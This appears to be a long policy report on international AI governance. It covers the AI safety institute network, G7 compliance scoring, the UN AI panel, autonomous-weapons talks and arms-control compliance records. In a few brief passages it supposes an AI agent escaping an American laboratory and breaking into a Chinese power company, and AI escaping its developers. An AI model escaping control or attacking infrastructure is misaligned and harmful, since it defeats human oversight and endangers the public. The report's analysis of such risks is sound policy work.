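The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. At the launch, experts from three members' institutes (the American, British and Singaporean) ran a first joint test of AI models, according to Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*.

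Since then, several AI bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). Britain is its coordinator. The UK government attributes the network's change of name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

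The network now works mostly on how to test models well. Members held technical workshops in San Diego in 2025 and met again in Seoul in 2026, both times alongside a large machine-learning conference (AI Security Institute, 2026). This work is useful because a threshold is of little use if two laboratories can test the same model and get different answers. The network's neutral name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in. But the network does not set limits, and national bodies have the most important access to models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI, for example, signed agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

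Spending is harder to track. Around the launch, the United States announced $3.8 million towards an international total of $11 million for safe AI. In March 2025 Britain opened a £5 million fund for AI security research, run by its institute. Canada's institute is part of a CAD 2.4 billion package that covers much more than the institute. None of these figures measures what the members spend on joint work.

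### How researchers score the G7

Almost nobody checks whether governments keep their summit promises, but the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked the G7's since 1996. Its volunteers pick about 20 commitments after each summit and search public records for what each member did about them. Politicians use the results. In 2015, German Chancellor Angela Merkel cited the group's compliance figure of about 80 percent and noted that Germany had scored 87.

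Each of the eight members gets +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance, or −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. The group averages the eight scores and converts the result:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of 0 therefore becomes 50 percent. A G7 in which every government half-fulfilled every promise would score 50 percent, so the percentage is not the share of promises kept.

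At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders promised efforts to make AI foster "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" for workers. The analysts turned this into rules:

| Score | What a government had to do |
|---|---|
| +1 | Take at least four strong actions, such as paying for retraining or funding research on how AI changes jobs |
| 0 | Take one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones, such as attending a meeting |
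| −1 | Do less than that, act against the promise, or promote AI at work without including disadvantaged groups |

Seven members received +1 and France received 0. The average is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, and (0.875 + 1) ÷ 2 gives 93.75 percent, which the report rounds to 94.

### What a score of 94 percent is worth

The scoring rules for this pledge count the actions a government takes, not their results, so a government could get full marks for four strong actions even if AI made its labour market less equal.

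A promise to "foster" something is also hard to break. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) lets us roughly test this. A commitment to take "actions that support biological diversity and restore nature" scored 100 percent. The lowest score, 31 percent, went to a promise to produce a specific document, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. Some specific promises still do well, such as the G7's 2024 promise to provide Ukraine with about $50 billion in loans by the end of that year, which scored 100 percent. Leaders can evidently keep a precise promise they care about, so a high score is more impressive for a pledge that a government could plainly have broken.

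Many of the actions would probably have happened anyway. Canada's record on AI and work includes CAD 79.1 million for a telecommunications project by Ericsson, and the American record includes up to $458 million for a chip factory in Indiana. Governments also count such actions when they report on themselves. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), presents "existing and planned" programmes as the way members are carrying out a 2025 pledge, though programmes that predate the pledge cannot have resulted from it. Isolating the effect of the pledges would require comparing G7 members with similar countries outside the group, such as Australia or South Korea.

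Across all 20 commitments, the United States fell from 95 percent in December 2024 to 75 percent the following May, after Trump took office, so the scores can reflect a change of course. On AI and work, however, it kept its +1. The analysts wrote that Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI safety weakened the government's ability to enforce AI rules, but concluded that it did not undo enough of the earlier work on jobs and education to change the grade. That is defensible for a pledge about work, but the 94 percent is not a grade for AI policy in general.

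None of the scored pledges addresses severe risk; all are about spreading AI or its benefits. G7 leaders made at least 28 commitments on AI in 2024 and 47 in 2025, based on the shares given in Scott's *G7 France*. The research group scored three of them. One was the pledge on work. The other two, both from 2025, were about helping small firms adopt AI and using AI in energy supply, and each scored 88 percent.

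This partly reflects what the leaders now choose to promise. In 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then built a system for companies to report how they apply the code (OECD, *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). By 2025 the leaders' main AI text was a statement on "AI for Prosperity". *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found the governance of leading AI models mostly absent from that year's summit. The reporting system was updated in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from their summit in Évian, France, a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process. Those texts did include commitments on age-appropriate chatbots for children and on AI-generated child abuse material.

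### The UN panel and its American opponent

The UN started later and has the widest membership. In August 2025 a single General Assembly resolution created two bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and publish a yearly assessment of existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy.

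The United States opposed the panel in February 2026, when it demanded a recorded vote on the 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay also voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the yes votes came from about 61% of the membership. The United States had also cast the only vote against a resolution at the August meeting, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that resolution was about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, not the panel.

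The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technology. This is a weak objection to a panel that summarises research. It makes more sense as a worry that a shared scientific account of the risks would make it easier for other countries to argue for common rules.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), co-chaired by Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report in July. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The amount of software work AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The panel also warns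 that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a risk is clear. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The meeting produced a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

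In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills. Most of the other groups put safety first. Governments' interest in capacity-building may also help explain the New Delhi text. A government with no frontier developer, and little prospect of one, has more to gain from access to AI than from rules for a few American and Chinese companies. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the dialogue as a rare opportunity as other routes to cooperation shrink.

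Since 2025, the United States has backed international texts that promote AI and avoided those it associates with regulation. It refused to sign the Paris declaration and opposed the UN panel, but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration and, in June 2026, signed a statement on "AI opportunity" with 34 other countries. China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the founding agreement. Participants at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe saw the organization as more of an exercise in optics than a set of clear commitments. They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined.

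### Do voluntary forums lead to binding rules?

Supporters of voluntary forums argue that governments first agree on what the problem is and write it into law later. The best example is the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific review commissioned by the countries at the Bletchley summit. For the latest edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Tanner and colleagues write that the incident rules in California's SB 53 draw on the report, and participants at their meeting said that the report's categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law.

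The Californian link is fairly solid, but only for the law's content. The state's legislature did not need an international review to start legislating, since it had passed SB 1047, a stricter bill, before the first full edition of the report came out. The Chinese link is weaker evidence because the participants spoke anonymously and China deals with severe risks mostly in standards and voluntary documents.

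Critics think voluntary promises take the place of binding ones, because a government can point to a signature or a compliance score of 94 percent when asked what it has done. The Seoul thresholds fit this account well, since ministers got credit for the announcement in 2024 and no institution was responsible for following up.

If that were the usual pattern, the countries that hosted summits should have been slow to legislate, but their records are mixed. South Korea passed its AI Framework Act, with duties for very large models, seven months after the Seoul summit. France is subject to the EU's AI Act. Britain was still defending its sector-by-sector approach to regulation in June 2026, and India has passed one AI-related law in a decade by Stanford HAI's count. Legislators in South Korea and the EU were working on their laws before South Korea and France hosted their summits, so the summits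 probably did not cause them. On this evidence, voluntary forums have influenced how some laws describe severe risk, but there is little sign that they made governments more or less willing to legislate.

A government can also make a voluntary scheme binding directly, by requiring companies to take part. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* proposes this for the Hiroshima reports, either through legislation or as a condition of public contracts and funding. California did something similar with SB 53, which made the safety frameworks that leading developers already published a legal requirement.

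## Military AI: UN votes, voluntary pledges and the US–China talks

Most agreements between governments on AI leave out its military uses. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. States discuss military uses in separate forums, and have spent longest on *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without direct human intervention. These talks began in 2014, nine years before the Bletchley Park summit, and are the longest test of whether states will accept binding international rules on AI. In November 2026, states agreed to continue them for two more years.

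### Talks in which every country has a veto

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. The detailed rules are in separate protocols, such as one on incendiary weapons, and the parties can add more. They decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single party objects. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story, the CCW has not passed any new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is nearly right, although the parties agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

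In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which also works by consensus. From 2023 its task was to draft the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding. The draft takes a *two-tier approach*: it would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects a commander cannot control, and restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets or how long they operate. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

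A year later the group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country led the talks, said that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Those countries are all the parties to the CCW, but under a consensus rule their agreement means only that none of them objected, and it doesn't show that all 128 want a treaty.

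The group's mandate ran out just before the CCW's review conference, which takes place every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. In a video message to the conference, he asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

The conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Reuters' *Israel, Russia, US oppose UN members talks about regulating 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia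 and Israel opposed them. Before dawn on November 21, the parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

Deen called this result a dead end and Bot Mutiny called it a collapse, but the Associated Press headline, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), could pass for modest good news. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass could also look half empty. A tally of international agreements on AI would count the outcome as a success.

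Nakamitsu has a point, since the parties have moved from listing the elements of an instrument to working on the instrument itself. But the 2028 date has little force, because Russia or any other party can still object to the text. Twelve years after they began, the talks have not created a legal duty for any state.

### Four years of votes

The UN General Assembly also debates autonomous weapons. It decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on the subject are not binding. Every year the First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft in October or November, and the full Assembly votes on it again, usually in December. Votes below are listed as for, against and abstaining.

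| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | China | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Against | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2026 | 163 for | – | – | – | – | – | – |

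The countries' votes come from the United Nations for 2023, from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The last source lists only the states that voted no or abstained, so the table counts India, which is in neither group, as a yes. The committee figure for 2026 is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

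Between 2023 and 2024, the yes votes rose from 152 to 166 in the full Assembly but fell from 164 to 161 in the committee. Attendance explains most of this difference. The Assembly's 2023 vote was on December 22, when many delegates had probably left for the holidays, and only 167 countries voted, compared with 184 the next year. As a share of the votes cast, support was between 90 and 93 percent in all six votes from 2023 to 2025, so a headline about record or falling support may only reflect attendance.

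The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a clerical error, because Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained.

### What a changed vote shows

The United States made the most striking change, voting yes twice and then no. The text it rejected in 2025 was milder than the one it had supported in 2024, so stricter wording cannot explain the change. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) notes that the 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to all states, including those outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" and asked the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23,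 No. 6* links the American votes in the 2025 session to the change of president.

The US position on a treaty changed much less. The Biden administration also opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and preferred a voluntary code of conduct. It could vote for the resolutions because they asked for reports and meetings rather than a ban. By the time of its no vote in 2025, the United States had stopped supporting even discussion at the UN, and a few months later it also stopped supporting the UN's scientific panel on AI.

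India moved in the other direction, from voting no to abstaining to voting yes. Yet shortly before the 2026 review conference, the Austrian newspaper Heute, in *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), named India with the United States, Russia and Israel as the states blocking binding rules. Reuters and the Associated Press do not mention India in their accounts of the conference's outcome, so its role there is uncertain. Voting yes in New York would not contradict objecting in Geneva, because the New York resolutions are not binding and a single objection in Geneva is enough to block an agreement.

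China has consistently abstained in the UN votes, but since 2018 it has said it would support a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started and can expand their own abilities through learning. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and the ban would still allow a drone that hunts targets on its own but can be switched off.

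Some less powerful states also have doubts. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's list. They have good reason to fear a Russian attack and may not want to give up a weapon that Russia keeps. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in the full Assembly's 2025 vote.

These votes are most useful as a measure of how isolated the opponents are, because voting yes commits a government to almost nothing. In December 2025, 164 states voted for the resolution, but only 42 had signed the statement three months earlier saying they were ready to negotiate.

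### Pledges on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military uses of AI, including software that suggests targets, plans logistics or sorts intelligence. At the first summit, the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Neither the declaration nor the texts agreed at the summits are binding.

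| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

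The hosts did not invite Russia to The Hague. Israel attended but did not sign, and India endorsed neither of the first two REAIM texts.

China endorsed the Hague document, a short appeal for responsible use in line with international law. It did not endorse the more detailed Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. That provision probably does not explain China's refusal, since Xi Jinping accepted much the same principle in talks with President Biden two months later. China may have been reluctant to endorse a text that American allies had drafted.

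The United States had endorsed both earlier REAIM texts and written the political declaration, but it declined to sign the A Coruña text. Support for REAIM's texts fell by about 40 percent between Seoul and A Coruña, while the civilian AI summits were gaining signatories.

A political declaration has no withdrawal procedure, so a government that loses interest can simply stop attending meetings. Like a count of old national AI strategies, the political declaration's total of 58 can therefore include governments that no longer take part. It still includes the United States, whatever its current government thinks of the text.

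The declaration contains some useful commitments. States should ensure that senior officials oversee high-risk uses, that personnel understand the limits of the systems they use, and that someone can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the revised version omitted this. Much of the rest matched rules that the American military already had. A 2012 Pentagon directive, updated just before the declaration, requires senior review of many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. An American endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the promise changed anything, as with the G7's pledges on AI. The evidence is stronger when a country without such rules endorses the declaration and then writes some.

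Part of this work has moved to the UN, where the Netherlands proposed a resolution on military AI. The full General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. The main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The US vote against informal talks fits its general objection to UN work on AI better than it fits a concern about losing a weapon.

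### What the United States and China have said to each other

The United States and China have the two largest military budgets and most of the strongest AI models, so an agreement between them could matter more than a declaration by 60 other countries. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without a joint statement. On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no document, but both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting.

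The commitment covers the decision to launch, but not the software that detects an attack and advises the president. Under the Lima statement, a president who has ten minutes to decide and trusts a false alarm from an AI system still counts as being in control.

A year later the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a broader demand that humans keep control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls this resolution and the Dutch one pioneering efforts. The American, British and French governments had all publicly committed to human control over nuclear weapons in 2022, so they more likely objected to the Assembly setting terms for their nuclear forces than to human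 control itself.

Under President Trump, the talks with China resumed in a broader form. After a summit with Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could keep Chinese officials from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, for example if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company.

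A channel is only useful if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. The AI channel will need named officials on both sides and an agreed definition of an incident. It would also have to work when the government that caused the incident would rather keep it secret.

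Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and their governments gave several accounts of what they had agreed:

- Trump said that both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.
- The Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

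Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports the first two in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent's version comes from Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), where "SI" means superintelligence. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement Bessent described.

The accounts are compatible but describe different promises. The Chinese wording does not mention weapons and could refer to civilian AI that escapes its developers. Bessent's wording does mention weapons, but an officer who switches on an air defence system in the morning could count as "involved" in what it shoots down that afternoon. If the promise meant that a human must approve each attack, it would go further than anything the United States has accepted in the CCW. American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules that same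 month.

The Lima statement is therefore still the firmest commitment between the two countries on military AI, because both governments' written accounts include the same point. The commitment Bessent reported would be as firm if China published matching words. Even then, neither commitment would be a treaty, and neither government has offered the other a way to check compliance.

### Is a treaty without the military powers worth having?

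Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the CCW, either among willing states or through the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto. States have gone outside the CCW before. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them, and Canada invited the governments that wanted a ban to write one. In December 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW failed to start negotiations on them in 2006. A treaty followed in 2008. The landmine treaty now has about 160 parties and the cluster munitions treaty about 110, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither.

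Supporters say these treaties worked anyway, because they made the weapons shameful. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost disappeared. The United States never joined, but it has barely used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. Even the UN votes show some effect. In December 2025, Russia was the only country to vote against a General Assembly resolution promoting the landmine treaty.

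The American example is less convincing than it looks, because Congress banned the export of these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and an army that moves fast has its own reasons to avoid minefields. The stigma has also been weakest where the military need was greatest. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions on a large scale in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending landmines in 2024, and several of Russia's neighbours have since decided to leave the landmine treaty.

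Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines. An inspector can recognise and count mines, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. Autonomy is also becoming more valuable to armies, because a drone that finds its own target can keep operating when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. When governments gave up landmines, many of their generals thought they could manage without them, but few generals think that about autonomous drones.

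Counting the states outside a treaty is a poor way to judge how many of the weapons it covers. Six countries voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in December 2025, about 3 percent of the UN's members. But three of them, the United States, Russia and Israel, accounted for about 44 percent of the world's military spending in 2024, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is the extreme case. By October 2025 it had 95 signatures and 74 parties, compared with a single ratification for the Council of Europe's AI convention. But it covers no warheads, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

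A treaty that only willing countries join could still help limit the spread of autonomous weapons, because most armies will buy them rather than develop them. If 100 countries agreed not to buy drones that attack people without human approval, manufacturers would have a reason to design drones that require it, and treaty members that make weapons could not sell the banned kind to anyone. The treaty would also give courts and allied armies a shared definition of what is forbidden. It would do much less to reduce the risk of two major powers fighting each other with systems that react faster than their commanders can follow.

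The argument for keeping the talks in the CCW is that its rules reach the states that matter most. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely, and all five powers that rejected the landmine treaty have accepted that ban. But drones like those used in Ukraine are already central to military planning, which blinding lasers never were.

Governments may not have to choose between weak rules on autonomous weapons that bind the major powers and strict rules that bind most other countries, because they already have both for landmines. The CCW's 1996 restrictions bind the same five powers and, for example, require armies to record where they lay mines, while about 160 other states have given up landmines altogether. The seven governments that lost in Geneva could start on strict rules for autonomous weapons in 2027 without waiting to see what Russia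 accepts in 2028.

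## Arms control records as a guide to whether an AI treaty would be kept

No treaty on AI is in force yet, so evidence on whether governments would keep one has to come from other fields. Arms control is the closest, because the parties are often rivals and each can gain by cheating while the others comply. A state's record under earlier treaties may not show how it would treat a new one, because the same state can keep one treaty while breaking another. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union was breaching one treaty by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. During the same period it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under another treaty while American inspectors watched.

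### Violation, withdrawal and never joining

A state that ignores a treaty's rules may or may not be breaking the law.

| What the state does | Legal position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the treaty and breaks it | Unlawful | Soviet Union, biological weapons, 1975–1992 |
| Leaves under the treaty's exit clause | Lawful, if it gives the required notice | Poland, landmines, 2026 |
| Never joins | Lawful | India, nuclear weapons |
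| Breaks the treaty, then leaves | The earlier breach stays unlawful | North Korea, nuclear weapons, 2003 |
| "Suspends" a treaty that has no suspension clause | Disputed | Russia, New START, 2023 |

A count of non-participating states puts India and North Korea in the same group, although North Korea promised to forgo nuclear weapons and India never did. Only a violation is direct evidence that a government breaks its word. A lawful withdrawal shows that its promises can end, which other parties can plan for. Refusing to join may even be a sign of honesty, since a government that wanted to cheat would find it easiest to sign the treaty and then break it.

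### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A party that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. Its leaders had recently set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug industry and later employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government formally reported a Soviet violation in January 1984. A senior scientist from the weapons programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. In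 April 1992, 17 years after the Soviet Union joined the convention, President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed.

The violation may never have ended. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it. The public evidence for this is thinner than for the Soviet period. It includes costly renovations at a military virus institute, which would also suit a vaccine laboratory, and Russia's repeated reports of "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

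Those reports are part of a yearly exchange of information that no treaty requires, which is the only routine check the parties have. Just over 110 of the 186 parties took part in 2024, and North Korea last sent a report in 1990. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheaters while exposing commercial secrets and its own defensive research.

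Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme quickly. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid its biological weapons from UN teams with far greater powers than treaty inspectors would have had. But it had to admit to having the weapons in 1995, after four years of inspections, whereas the Soviet programme went 17 years without any.

### Nuclear weapons: detection without a remedy

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five countries may keep their nuclear weapons but must pursue disarmament. All other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. All of them except South Sudan have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it.

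North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992. Within months, the IAEA found that samples did not match North Korea's plutonium declaration. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the announcement one day before it took effect. After a deal with the United States collapsed, it declared in January 2003 that it was out and that it needed to give only the one day's notice remaining from 1993. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

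The NPT allows a country to withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. According to the U.S. State Department, North Korea was already violating the treaty when it announced its exit, and it still has inspection duties. The NPT's parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. Inspectors had found a discrepancy 14 years before North Korea tested a bomb. The main failure was in the response rather than in detection, because other governments knew that North Korea had something to hide but could not agree on action strong enough to stop it.

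Compliance with the NPT has been much worse among countries that had both the means and a motive to build a bomb than among its parties as a whole. The IAEA's board has found six countries (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria) in breach of their inspection agreements, out of about 186 parties that promised not to have nuclear weapons. About 97 percent therefore have no such finding, but that figure gives the Vatican and Tuvalu the same weight as Iraq. The countries with both means and motive would be a better denominator.

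The treaty probably still helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today. American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also explain some of the difference.

The five recognised nuclear powers have a vaguer duty, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and inspectors cannot measure good faith. The United States considers itself in compliance, but many countries without nuclear weapons disagree. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*), and the two before it had also failed.

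### Missiles and warheads: from inspections to no limits

Washington and Moscow have the longest record of arms control between rivals.

| Treaty | What it limited | Main means of verification | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | US withdrawal, 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites, plus on-site inspections until 2001 | US withdrawal, 2019 |
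| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Inspections and data exchange | Expiry, 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year, and data exchange | Expiry, 2026 |

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly complied with arms control limits when the other side could see whether they did. The main Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. Under the INF Treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, and according to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a banned missile in 2008. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the accusation.

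New START followed a similar path. The United States and Russia both met its limits by the deadline in February 2018. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022. In early 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation. President Vladimir Putin then suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. The United States responded by withholding data and inspections, but it kept to the limits, according to the State Department. American officials thought Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but they could not count the warheads on individual missiles to check.

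New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without an agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but an American official denied knowing of one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The Trump administration refused to keep observing the old limits because they did not restrain Russia enough and left out China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to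 the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that agreement sets no limit on weapons.

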